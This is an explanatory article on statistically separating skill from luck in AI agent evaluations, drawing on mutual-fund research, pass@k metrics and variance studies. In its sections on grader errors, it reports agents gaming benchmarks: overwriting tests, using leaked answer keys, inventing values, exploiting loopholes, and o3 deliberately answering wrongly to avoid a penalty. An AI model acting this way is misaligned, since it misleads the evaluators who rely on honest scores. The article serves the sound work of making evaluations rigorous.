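# Telling skill from luck when testing AI agents

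## Why a good score may be luck

An AI agent is a language model together with its scaffold, the software that lets the model use tools and act over many steps. A coding agent, for example, reads a bug report, searches the program's files, edits them and runs the tests. Companies test agents to choose which one to deploy, and safety researchers test them to learn whether they can do something dangerous, such as break into a computer network. The test is a set of tasks, and a grader (a program, another model or a person) checks whether the agent met each task's success criterion. A run, or trial, is one complete attempt by an agent at one task, from a fresh start. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* uses much the same terms. It separates the outcome from the agent's account of it, since an agent may say it booked a flight when the airline's database contains no such booking.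 It also points out that a test measures the model and scaffold together, so the same model in a new scaffold is a new agent.

The tasks have grown longer as models have improved. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that public models' abilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Even a simple success rate can mislead. An agent with a 50% success rate may always solve the same half of the tasks and never the rest, or it may have an even chance on every task. Real agents lie somewhere between. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), one agent passed 24 tasks at least once in five runs, but passed only 12 of them every time.

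So a score mixes skill with luck, and an evaluator would like to separate them. Luck is the difference between the observed score and the average the agent would get if the test were repeated endlessly. Skill is the amount by which that long-run average, under stated test conditions, exceeds a stated no-skill comparison, such as the average of a program that chooses at random. For example, if an agent solves 15 of 20 tasks but its long-run average is 12, and a random program averages 10, then skill accounts for 2 of the solved tasks and luck for 3, but the evaluator sees only the total of 15. Financial economists have worked on the same problem for decades, because a fund manager's good record may also be luck, and evaluators of AI can use many of their methods.

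### Why identical runs differ

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random. The temperature setting controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token, so identical runs should in principle give identical text.

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt, even when it is set to always pick the most probable token, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles users' requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, and the batch size changes the order of the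 additions. Other people's requests can therefore alter the last digits of a probability, and when two tokens are almost tied, those digits determine which one the model picks. Engineers can rewrite the arithmetic to remove this effect, but an evaluator who tests a model on somebody else's server can't control whether they do.

In a short answer, the change may amount to a synonym, but in an agent's run, each step becomes part of the input to the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) gives an example from a coding test. One agent ran twice at temperature 0 on a task that required adding a method to the Django web framework. The first 93 tokens of its reasoning were the same in both runs. In one run, the agent then planned to search for a particular class, looked inside a single file, put the new method in the wrong place and failed. In the other, it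 planned to check the source code, searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded. Bjarnason and colleagues expect such effects to grow with the length of the task, which is plausible, but they left testing on longer tasks to future work.

The machines that run a test also add noise to the score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes runs that failed because of a momentary spike in memory use. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates seemed to vary with the time of day, but did not measure the effect.

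### A thousand agents with no skill

If 1,000 agents each have a 50 percent chance of solving each of 20 tasks, as if by coin toss, about 21 of them will solve 15 or more. Twenty tosses have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, equally likely outcomes, and 21,700 of those (2.07 percent) contain at least 15 successes. There is a 72 percent chance that at least one agent will solve 17 or more. If a developer publishes only the best agent's score, readers see something like 85 percent and learn nothing about the other 999 agents.

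The calculation assumes that results are independent, meaning that one success or failure does not make another more likely. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that this assumption is less credible for agents than for simpler systems. The assumption is adequate for the definitions, which all fit the same example.

The null hypothesis is that the agent has no skill, which here means it has a 50 percent chance of success on every task. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the one observed. For 15 successes in 20 tasks, it is 0.021. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when p is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the agent has no skill. In the example, all 21 high scorers have p-values of 0.021 or less, but none of them has any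 skill.

Anthropic's hardware experiment kept the model and scaffold fixed and varied the memory and processor limits. Tripling the limits changed the success rate so little that chance alone would produce a change at least that large in 40 percent of such comparisons (p = 0.40). Removing the limits raised the score by 6 percentage points over the strictest setting, with p below 0.01.

An evaluator who declares an agent skilled if it has 15 or more successes in 20 runs can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an unskilled agent that reaches 15 successes, which happens 2.1 percent of the time. A miss is a skilled agent that falls short. Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size when the effect exists. For an agent whose true chance of success on each task is 70 percent, the power is only 42 percent, so the evaluator misses its skill in the other 58 percent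 of tests. For an agent with a true chance of 80 percent, the power is 80 percent. With 20 runs, an evaluator can therefore detect a large skill fairly reliably but will often miss a moderate one.

A confidence interval gives the range of true values that fit the data. For 15 successes in 20, the 95 percent interval runs from about 51 to 91 percent. The "95 percent" means that if the test were repeated many times, at least 95 percent of the intervals built this way would contain the true value.

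Financial economists mostly study average returns, which they usually assess with the t-statistic, the average divided by its standard error. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of observations. *Luck versus Skill in the Cross-Section of Mutual Fund Returns* (Fama and French, 2010) gives figures for the American stock market from January 1984 to September 2006 (273 months). The market returned an average of 0.64 percent a month more than the risk-free rate (the interest on one-month Treasury bills), with a standard deviation of 4.36 percent. The standard error is therefore 4.36/√273, or 0.26, and the t-statistic is 2.42. A t-statistic above about 2 corresponds to p below 0.05.

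The Sharpe ratio is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of returns, here 0.64/4.36, or about 0.15 a month. It leaves out the number of observations. Multiplying it by the square root of the number of months gives the t-statistic, so at this ratio a record needs more than 15 years to reach a t-statistic of 2.

Alpha is the return left after subtracting what the portfolio's market and style exposures would have earned. For example, a fund that moves 1.2 times as much as the market would be expected to beat the risk-free rate by 9.6 percent in a year when the market beats it by 8 percent. If the fund beats it by 10 percent, its alpha is 0.4 percent.

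Agent evaluations use several success rates. For a given task, pass@1 is the chance of success in one run, pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k runs, and pass^k is the chance that all k runs succeed. If an agent succeeds in 75 percent of its runs, its pass@3 is 98 percent and its pass^3 is 42 percent. Pass@3 is the relevant measure for a programmer who can check every attempt and keep a good one, but a customer who wants refunds handled properly every time needs a high pass^3.

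In practice the evaluator has n runs of a task, c of them successful, and estimates both rates by counting combinations:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)  and  pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With 3 successes in 5 runs there are 10 possible pairs. In 3 of them both runs succeed and in 1 both fail, so pass^2 is 0.3 and pass@2 is 0.9. Plugging the observed 60 percent into 1 − (1 − 0.6)² gives 0.84 instead, and *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that this shortcut is too low on average.

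The formula for pass^k comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents. The best agent tested on retail tasks had a pass@1 of about 61 percent and a pass^8 of about 25 percent. If the agent's chance of success had been 61 percent on every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2 percent. It must therefore have been dependable on some tasks and poor on others, a difference that the 61 percent average doesn't show.

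### The fund manager problem

Many funds trade shares to try to beat the market, and after some years a few have excellent records. An investor has to decide whether those managers are worth their fees. Part of a good record may require no skill. Cochrane and Moskowitz note in *Luck versus Skill* that a manager can raise returns by borrowing, or by buying shares that swing more than the market does, and that an investor could do as much with an index fund. Alpha is the return that remains after that part is removed.

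What remains is still partly chance. Fama and French, whose sample averages 1,308 funds, write that "given the multitude of funds, many have extreme returns by chance." Cochrane's notes on their paper explain that if returns vary over time with standard deviation σ, luck alone spreads the average returns of different funds by σ/√T after T periods. If each fund strays from its benchmark by 2 percent in a typical month, then after ten years luck spreads the averages by 2/√120, or 0.18 percent a month, about 2.2 percent a year. About 30 of 1,308 funds without any skill would then have beaten their benchmarks by an average of more than 4.4 percent a year over the decade, a record few investors would attribute to luck.

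The winning fund managers may well include good ones, but they also include bad ones who got lucky, as Chicago Booth's *Measuring Chance* explains. Barras, Scaillet and Wermers (2010), in *False Discoveries in Mutual Fund Performance*, use the term "false discoveries" for funds whose alphas are significant by luck alone. Researchers disagree about how many of the others have real skill. Fama and French tried to find out by simulating a world without skill, but Harvey and Liu (2022), in *Luck versus Skill in the Cross Section of Mutual Fund Returns*, found that this method can overlook skilled funds.

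The terms carry over to agents as follows.

| Judging a fund | Testing an agent |
|---|---|
| The fund | The agent: one model in one scaffold |
| One month's return | The result on one task, or in one run |
| The market return, adjusted for the fund's exposures | The score of the no-skill comparison |
| Alpha | Skill |

Most published work that applies these financial tools to AI concerns trading agents, but *Foresight Arena* (2026) applies them to agents that forecast events. It defines alpha as how far an agent's error falls below that of the market's consensus forecast. In a simulation, three agents had skill by design because they received information about the true probabilities. After 50 rounds, all three had positive alphas, the highest with a t-statistic of 1.37, but none was significant because the test had too little power to detect their skill. For coding agents and tests of dangerous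 abilities, the correspondence in the table is an analogy, and numbers based on it alone are illustrative.

### Where funds and agents differ

A fund cannot relive 2008. An agent can attempt the same task a hundred times, and this gives the evaluator an advantage that no investor has: luck on a given task shrinks as the runs accumulate. The advantage ends at the edge of the task set. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, split the variance of an average score over M tasks, with N runs of each, into two parts:

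variance = (τ² + w/N) / M.

Here τ² is the variance of the true success probability across tasks, and w is the average variance of a single run within a task. More runs of each task reduce only the w term. Their example is an agent that succeeds 20 percent of the time on three quarters of all tasks and 80 percent of the time on the rest, for an overall rate of 35 percent. If an evaluator draws 20 tasks at random, the standard error of the score is 10.7 percentage points with one run of each task and 6.5 with ten. More runs can never bring it below 5.8, because the other tasks remain untested.

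Agents are also often built on the same models. The six agents that Bjarnason and colleagues tested use three models, one of which is a fine-tuned version of another. Funds resemble each other too, since many hold the same shares, but they are not variants of three or four originals. If the 1,000 agents above were variants of a few models, and variants of one model tended to fail the same tasks, the expected number of high scorers would still be 21, but the actual number could be zero in one test and a hundred in the next. Finding many high scorers would then be much weaker evidence of skill than if the agents' results were independent.

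The most important difference for safety is that an investor can discount a manager's lucky results, but an agent's lucky success at a dangerous task may do the same harm as a skilled one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) excludes safety from its overall reliability score because an average would hide an agent that behaves safely 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1 percent. At 1 percent per run, the chance of at least one catastrophe in 100 independent runs is 63 percent. Anyone testing for a dangerous ability therefore has to track pass@k, even when pass@1 is close to zero, and should usually worry more about missing the ability than about a false positive.

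### The order of an evaluator's decisions

Each decision depends on the ones before it, so the order matters.

1. State the claim: which agent, which tasks, under which conditions, and against which no-skill comparison.
2. Run the agent repeatedly on the same tasks to measure how much its results vary.
3. Work out from that variation how many runs the claim needs. Where long runs cost too much, find ways to learn more from each.
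4. Compare the scores with the luck distribution, the spread of scores that would appear if no agent had any skill.
5. With many agents, estimate how many of the apparent finds are false. With a score that is the best of many tries, correct for the search.
6. For a dangerous task, ask what success rate a clean sheet (a set of runs with no success) still leaves possible, and how few successes are enough to act on.

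The evaluator can only then conclude that the agent is skilled, that it is dangerous, or that the evidence does not yet support a judgement.

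## Stating the claim and choosing the no-skill comparison

An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 35 percent of the airline tasks in τ-bench, the customer-service test. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that a program that does nothing passes 38 percent of them. Many of the tasks are requests that the airline's rules forbid, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and on these the grader passes any run that leaves the booking database unchanged. Measured against the do-nothing program, the GPT-4o agent's skill is minus 3 percentage points.

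### What a testable claim contains

"The agent is good" isn't a testable claim, because it doesn't define failure. A testable claim specifies the exact agent, the tasks, the budget for each run, the scorer, and the margin over a no-skill comparison. For example, a hypothetical claim could be that the model's 1 November version, in a given scaffold and with at most 2 million tokens per run, correctly settles at least 10 percentage points more of a shop's refund requests than a script that refuses every request. The scorer would check the final state of the order database.

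Naming the agent takes care. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks (published sets of tasks with a grader) and found that Together AI, a company that hosts open models, had replaced DeepSeek's R1 model with a newer version under the same name. OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many hosts, could answer one call with a model stored at 4-bit precision and the next with an 8-bit version. The scaffold also needs to be identified. τ-bench comes with four, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) points out that one of them ends the run when the model writes a malformed tool call, while another tolerates the same mistake.

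The choice of tasks and budget limits how far a result generalizes. Kapoor and colleagues used 50 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test based on real bug reports, so their scores apply to other bug reports only to the extent that the 50 resemble them. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that cybersecurity agents keep improving as their token budget grows by orders of magnitude. An agent's failure on a small budget is therefore weak evidence about what an attacker with a much larger one could do.

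The scorer determines what "solve" means. According to research that Kirgis and colleagues cite, project maintainers would refuse to merge half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the tests. "Passes the tests" and "fixes the bug acceptably" are different claims with different success rates. The margin should be the smallest advantage that would change the evaluator's decision. The evaluator should set it before seeing any scores, because afterwards it is easy to pick a margin that the agent clears.

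### The regression that defines alpha

To calculate alpha, financial economists first estimate a fund's exposures with a factor regression. A factor is the return of a simple portfolio that an investor could hold by following a fixed rule, without judging individual companies. With four factors, the regression for each day t is:

r(t) − f(t) = α + β₁·MKT(t) + β₂·SIZE(t) + β₃·GROWTH(t) + β₄·MOM(t) + ε(t)

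- r(t) − f(t) is the agent's return minus the interest on Treasury bills.
- MKT is the return of the whole market minus the interest on Treasury bills. β₁, the market beta, is the number of percentage points the agent's return tends to move when the market moves by one point and the other factors stand still.
- SIZE is the return of small companies minus that of the market, GROWTH is the return of the Nasdaq 100 index minus that of the market, and MOM (momentum) is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers. Their betas measure how far the agent leans towards each style.
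- ε(t) is the part of the day's return that the factors leave unexplained. It averages zero.
- α is the agent's alpha, as a daily average.

The regression finds the alpha and betas that minimize the sum of the squared ε(t). The four beta terms add up to the return of a no-skill portfolio with the agent's exposures.

Without this step, every invested agent looks skilled in a rising market. Suppose one agent keeps 60 percent of its money in an index fund and the rest in Treasury bills, another keeps 90 percent in the fund, and neither picks stocks. In a year when the market beats Treasury bills by 10 percentage points, the agents beat them by 6 and 9 points, so the second looks better. In a year when the market trails Treasury bills by 20 points, the agents trail them by 12 and 18 points, so the first looks better, having beaten the market by 8 points. The regression gives betas of 0.6 and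 0.9 and an alpha of zero for both agents in both years.

Alpha depends on which factors the regression includes, because returns from any omitted exposure count as skill. If the regression left out GROWTH, an agent that always held technology shares would show a positive alpha whenever those shares did well.

### Trading agents against the market

Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, applied this regression to 91 runs of trading agents. Wang's benchmark, rta-bench-1, replays three periods of the American stock market: the rally of 2026 (up to 11 November), the bear market of 2022, and the crash and rebound of 2020. After every fifth trading day, the agent receives prices, indicators and headlines for 56 large companies and replies with orders. The simulator fills the orders at the next day's opening price and deducts trading costs. The agent starts with $100,000 and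 may hold at most ten stocks. Wang tested six models from four companies, ranging from the small open model Llama 3.2 3B to mid-size commercial models such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A replay of the past can give an agent an edge that no real trader has. Many such tests match headlines to prices by date, so a headline from 16:05 appears beside the 16:00 closing price, and the agent can trade at a price that does not yet reflect the news. Wang measured the effect using a simple rule that buys after good earnings news and sells short after bad. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 0.32 percent per trade. When each headline appeared only after its minute of publication and the rule traded at the next opening, it lost 0.07 percent. rta-bench-1 uses the second method.

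Wang also checked whether any other information from the future had reached the agent. The look-ahead check takes a finished run, replaces all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones, and feeds the model's recorded replies through the simulator again. If everything the agent saw up to that day stays the same, nothing from after that day had reached it. To test the check, Wang planted four kinds of leak in 12 runs. The check initially missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs because the chosen days were at fixed points in the period, and the agent had made no decision on those days. After Wang moved them to decision days, the check caught all 48 planted leaks and gave no false alarms.

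The models may also remember the test period, since they finished training after 2022. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, without giving it any data, how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022. It named the right direction 75 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for always guessing the more common direction. The agents therefore played both with real names and blind, with aliases in place of company names, day numbers in place of dates, and every price series starting at 100. The named run had the higher market beta in 38 of 43 matched pairs, and named runs returned 1.3 percentage points more on average. Knowing the names led the agents to take on more market exposure, but named runs did not produce significant alphas more often than blind ones.

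These are the returns of the blind runs, averaged by model, next to some simple alternatives:

| | 2026 rally | 2022 bear market | 2020 crash and rebound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | +8.1% | +1.4% | +25.4% |
| Worst model | −0.6% | −8.4% | +0.9% |
| Index fund (S&P 500) | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| All 56 stocks in equal parts | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |

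All six models beat the index in 2022 and none did in 2026, mainly because they kept much of their money in cash. In 2020, how well they did depends on the comparison. The 56 companies on their stock list are today's largest, so the list consists of firms that went on to do well, and an investor who held all of them would have earned 40.1 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model that year, beat the index but earned far less than that investor would have.

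None of the 91 runs had a significant alpha, and the largest t-statistic in absolute value was 1.79. In the median run, market and style exposure accounted for 78 percent of the return (counting gains and losses by their absolute size). The lack of a significant alpha in a single run is weak evidence against skill, because the standard error is about 7.2 percent a year and only an alpha of roughly 14 percent would have been significant. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3 percent a year, with a 95 percent interval from −4.7 to +0.1. A typical agent of this kind is therefore unlikely to have any skill, especially since the list of future winners should, if anything, have improved the results.

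Wang also used a no-skill comparison that doesn't require a list of factors. A program replaced the stock in each purchase or sale with a random one from the same sector, keeping the day and direction, and repeated this 1,000 times. An agent that picks stocks no better than chance should land, on average, at the 50th percentile of these random versions. The 91 runs averaged the 54th percentile. Seven were above the 95th and six were below the 5th, compared with the four or five expected by chance in each group.

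Because the day and the sector stay fixed, gains from a lucky week or a lucky industry don't count as skill at picking stocks. The comparison also excludes real skill at choosing when to invest or in which industry. The agents showed little sign of skill at timing either. On average they held 69 percent of their money in stocks at the market's peak in February 2020, 14 percent at its low in March, and 42 percent at the end of June, after most of the rebound.

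Two runs of the same model in the same period with different random seeds ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were only 8.7 points apart. One of GPT-5.6 Luna's 2026 runs returned 16.1 percent, well above the index, with an alpha of 11.1 percent a year and a t-statistic of 1.7. Another run with the same seed, on a slightly different version of the code, returned 1.5 percent with a negative alpha, and a leaderboard with one run per model could have shown either result.

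Wang's agents all used one general prompt and public information about very large companies, and they had no tools. An agent with better data might do better. Still, *From Knowing to Doing* (2026) reached a similar result with ten other agents that traded Chinese stocks between 2024 and 2026. It also hid the companies' identities, and the agents' returns again came from market and style exposure rather than stock selection.

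### Comparisons for other tasks

Outside finance there is no market return to subtract, so the evaluator has to build the no-skill comparison. The simplest is an agent that does nothing. Running one on τ-bench would have revealed the benchmark's problem before anyone tested a model. But comparing average scores can mislead. An agent that solves half of the possible airline tasks but leaves the database unchanged in only a tenth of the impossible ones scores 0.5 × 62 + 0.1 × 38, or about 35 percent. That is less than the 38 percent for doing nothing, even though this agent can complete tasks that one that does nothing can't. It also has a serious fault, because it grants requests it should refuse. Scoring the possible and impossible tasks separately shows both the ability and the fault. Another remedy is to pair each impossible request with a similar possible one and give credit only when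 the agent handles both correctly.

The problem is much smaller on τ-bench's retail tasks. Zhu and colleagues found that doing nothing passes 6 percent of them, and *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* reports that it passes 5 of 115.

A random agent is a better comparison when the task offers few choices. Based on Wang's method, one can be built by keeping fixed everything the agent should get no credit for and randomising the rest. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison for customer-service agents, so these numbers are only an illustration. A customer has four bookings and wants to cancel one of them. An agent that knows it must cancel something, but picks the booking at random, is right 25 percent of the time. If the real agent is right 70 percent of the time, its skill at finding the booking is 45 percentage points. Measuring its skill at recognising that the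 customer wanted a cancellation needs a different comparison, such as a random choice among all available actions.

A simple script can be harder to beat than random choice. Wang's trend-following rule, which needs no language model, earned more than the best model's average in both 2026 and 2020. If an agent beats random choice but does worse than a rule that costs nothing to run, a buyer has no reason to pay for the agent.

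Other scripts earn high scores by exploiting the grader. Some τ-bench tasks only check whether the reply contains a certain text, so a script that prints the whole database passes 40 percent of the airline tasks. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100 percent by overwriting the test files with a test that always passes. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) reports on an agent that scored 100 percent on six of eight benchmarks without solving any tasks. Such scores show that the grader needs repair. Subtracting them from other agents' scores would make no sense, because agents that attempt the tasks as intended don't overwrite the tests.

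Human baselines serve a different purpose, which is to show whether the agent is as good as a person who could do the job. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting both human and trivial baselines, using BIRD, a test of writing database queries, as their example. Doing nothing scores 0 percent on BIRD, a human expert scores 93 percent, and the best system on their list scores 75 percent. They note that 11.65 percent of the reference answers in a sample of 500 tasks were wrong, so errors in the answer key may account for part of the 18-point gap between the expert and the best system.

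### False skill that repeats

The do-nothing program passes the same 38 percent of airline tasks every time. Its pass^8 is therefore also 38 percent, which is perfect consistency without any skill. Repeated runs reduce luck, but they can't remove an error that recurs in every run. If an agent truly solves a share p of its tasks, and the grader also passes a share f of its failures, the average score approaches

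p + (1 − p)·f

as the runs accumulate. For illustration, let p be 30 percent and f be 20 percent. The score then approaches 44 percent. After 1,000 independent runs, the 95 percent interval is about 41 to 47 percent, and the true value lies far outside it. More runs would only make the evaluator more confident in the wrong number. Statistical corrections for having tried many strategies don't remove this kind of error either.

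To find such errors, the evaluator has to look at how the agent got its answers. Kapoor and colleagues recorded 21,730 runs for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which cost about $40,000, and had a language model check 2,184 of the transcripts against written criteria. In eight cases, an agent working on web research tasks found the answer key online, in a published copy of the benchmark or in a paper. Some of these agents still solved the task without using the key. On CORE-Bench, where the agent must run a scientific paper's code and report the results, some agents searched the code for a figure's labels instead of running it, guessed from prior knowledge, or typed invented values into the program.

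The inspection also found that the official τ-bench scaffold with worked examples took some of those examples from the test itself. Kapoor and colleagues had already spent about $1,000 on runs with this scaffold, and they discarded all of them. Repeating the runs would have given the same inflated scores, because the answers were in the prompt every time.

Even when different models pass the same task, they may all have used a shortcut. CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards and testing, searched its own evaluation logs in late 2025. One task asked agents to use a known software flaw to make a server stop responding. GPT-4o instead kept sending the server random data until it was overwhelmed, and the grader counted this as a success. On several tasks in the same benchmark, different models found the same loophole. An evaluator who saw only the scores might have concluded that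 these tasks were easy.

Faulty graders can also pass work that contains an honest mistake. KernelBench tests programs for graphics chips by running them on random numbers, but it never varies the shape of the data or its layout in memory. When Zhu and colleagues added tests that varied these, they found that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points.

The rate of false successes depends heavily on the benchmark, so a low rate on one doesn't imply a low rate on another. CAISI found successful cheating "relatively rare" on most of its tests. For example, o4-mini passed 5 of 498 SWE-bench tasks with code that satisfied the tests but did not properly fix the bug. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) audited 2,385 transcripts from 15 benchmarks and found evidence of exploitable flaws and cheating in 67 percent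 of the transcripts from one benchmark, Frontier Science. Where they could compare the score an agent got through an exploit with the score it would have got by doing the task as intended, the two differed by between 0.45 and 1.00.

Some repeatable errors make an agent look less able than it is, which matters most when the task is dangerous. In OSWorld, a test of using a computer's screen and programs, changes to websites broke 13 of the 46 browser tasks and lowered one leading agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. Kirgis and colleagues also cite a case in which OpenAI's model o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer questions wrongly because a good score would lead to a penalty. If an agent fails a dangerous task every time for reasons like these, the evaluator may conclude that the agent can't do the task.

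An evaluator can catch some of these errors before paying for many runs. One method is to plant a known fault, as Wang did with the look-ahead check. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* took a recorded τ-bench run that had passed and corrupted one change to the database, and the score correctly dropped from 1 to 0. The same grader passes an empty run on 5 retail tasks, so a grader can catch one kind of fault and miss another. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* checks each recorded pass against the saved steps of the run, the grading code and repeated runs. This can catch a pass that the benchmark's own grader doesn't reproduce.

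Reading transcripts is still needed to find shortcuts that nobody thought to plant, but it has limits too. On one of Kapoor and colleagues' benchmarks, people reviewed 49 of the violations that the language model had flagged and agreed with 87 percent of them, but they did not measure how many it had missed. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the purpose of the search should determine which error to minimise. A search for a rare and dangerous action, such as deleting a database, should flag anything suspicious, because a person can quickly dismiss a few false alarms.

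## Measuring how much results vary between runs

Once an evaluator has repaired the grader, the remaining differences between identical runs are luck, and repeating the runs shows how large they are. Bjarnason and colleagues ran a coding agent built on the open model DeepSWE-preview ten times on the 500 bug reports of SWE-bench Verified, without changing anything. The agent solved 28.8 percent of the tasks in its worst round (one run of every task) and 32.4 percent in its best. A developer who happened to see the worst round before a change that had no effect, and the best round after it, would have reported a gain of 3.6 points.

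### Three sources of variation

A benchmark's tasks are a sample, and another sample might have been easier or harder. On any one task, the agent may succeed in one run and fail in the next. And all runs in a batch (one session on the same servers) share that session's conditions, such as a slow connection that makes many of them time out. For an average over N tasks with m runs of each, spread evenly over B batches,

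variance = τ²/N + w/(N·m) + s²/B.

The first two terms come from Milletarì and Kundu's formula, where τ² is the variance between tasks and w is the variance between runs of one task. The third term adds s², the variance of the shock that a whole batch shares. More runs of the same tasks shrink only the w term. The τ² term shrinks only with more tasks and the s² term only with more batches, so doing a thousand runs in one afternoon does not reduce the shock they share.

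For illustration, let τ² and w both be 0.10, let s be 1 percentage point, and let there be 100 tasks. The standard error of the score, in percentage points, is then:

| | Claim about all similar tasks | Claim about these 100 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run of each task | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| 10 runs of each, in one batch | 3.5 | 1.4 |
| 10 runs of each, in ten batches | 3.3 | 1.0 |

The right-hand column is smaller because τ²/N drops out when the claim covers only the tasks in the benchmark. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, calls the score on a fixed set of tasks "benchmark accuracy" and the score on all similar tasks "generalized accuracy". NIST's summary, *New Report*, points out that two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

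*RecurSciBench* (2026), a test of research agents that improve themselves, gives standard errors for its fixed tasks. One agent scored 0.5053 before it improved itself and 0.5090 afterwards, a gain of 0.0037. The standard error of that difference is about 0.007, so the gain is too small to distinguish from luck.

### Ten rounds of each agent

Bjarnason and colleagues combined three open models with two scaffolds, their own minimal nano-agent and the fuller R2E-Gym, and tested each pair at the model's usual temperature and at temperature 0. Ten rounds of 500 tasks for each of these 12 configurations came to 60,000 runs. Within a configuration, the best and worst rounds were between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points apart. The table gives the average score and the standard deviation between rounds, in percent:

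| Model and scaffold | Usual temperature | Temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, nano-agent | 16.4 ± 0.7 | 16.4 ± 1.2 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 23.9 ± 1.4 | 22.3 ± 1.8 |
| DeepSWE-preview, nano-agent | 31.4 ± 1.0 | 20.4 ± 1.0 |
| DeepSWE-preview, R2E-Gym | 34.4 ± 1.5 | 19.2 ± 1.5 |
| Devstral-2, nano-agent | 63.5 ± 1.1 | 63.8 ± 1.6 |
| Devstral-2, R2E-Gym | 34.9 ± 1.5 | 35.4 ± 1.7 |

At temperature 0 the standard deviation rose in four of the six pairs and fell in none. Ten rounds give a standard deviation only to within about 25%, and none of the increases is significant on its own. Still, temperature 0 doesn't remove the noise. It can also make the agent worse. DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

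The median standard deviation was 1.5 points. The difference between two rounds has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √2, or about 2.1 points. Two rounds of the same agent will therefore differ by more than 2 points about a third of the time, and by more than 3 points about one time in six. A published improvement of 2 or 3 points, measured with one round per agent, is weak evidence that the new agent is better.

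The runs diverged very early. At DeepSWE-preview's usual temperature in nano-agent, the median pair of runs first differed at the 5th token, and at temperature 0 at the 56th. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were the 9th and 32nd tokens. In every case, the first difference came within the first 1 percent of the run. But runs with different text often have the same result. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding agent attempted each of 128 tasks eight times. It failed 83 of them every time and solved 10 every time, so all the variation in its score between runs came from the other 35.

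The amount of noise therefore depends on how many tasks lie near the limit of what the agent can do. *AgentLens* (2026) deliberately used a mid-range model for its repeated runs, and 16 of its 32 test points passed in some rounds and failed in others. *cua-speedrun* (2026), which measures how fast agents operate a computer, reports an agent that earned full credit in all five runs on 42 of 50 tasks and never earned it on six, so only two tasks varied. Bjarnason and colleagues' figures come from three open models on one benchmark, so their 1.5 points may not apply to another agent, whose noise needs to be measured separately.

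Noise also matters less when agents' scores are far apart. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents try to make whole programs run faster, tested eight agents in three rounds. An agent's result on a single task varied by 6.9 to 13.2 points on average, but its total score varied by only 0.6 to 3.9 points, because good and bad luck on different tasks partly cancelled out. The same agents came first, second and last in every round, while those in the middle changed places.

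### Intraclass correlation

Suppose a benchmark has only two tasks and an agent averages 50 percent. The agent may solve one task every time and the other never, or it may have an even chance on both. The intraclass correlation (ICC) distinguishes these cases. It is the share of the variance in single results that comes from differences between tasks:

ICC = τ² / (τ² + w).

In the first case the success probabilities are 1 and 0, each 0.5 from the average, so τ² is 0.25. Results never vary within a task, so w is 0 and the ICC is 1. In the second case τ² is 0, w is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the ICC is 0. If the agent instead succeeds 90 percent of the time on one task and 10 percent on the other, τ² is 0.4² = 0.16, w is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the ICC is 0.64. When results are pass or fail, two runs of the same task differ with probability 2w, which is 18 percent in this example.

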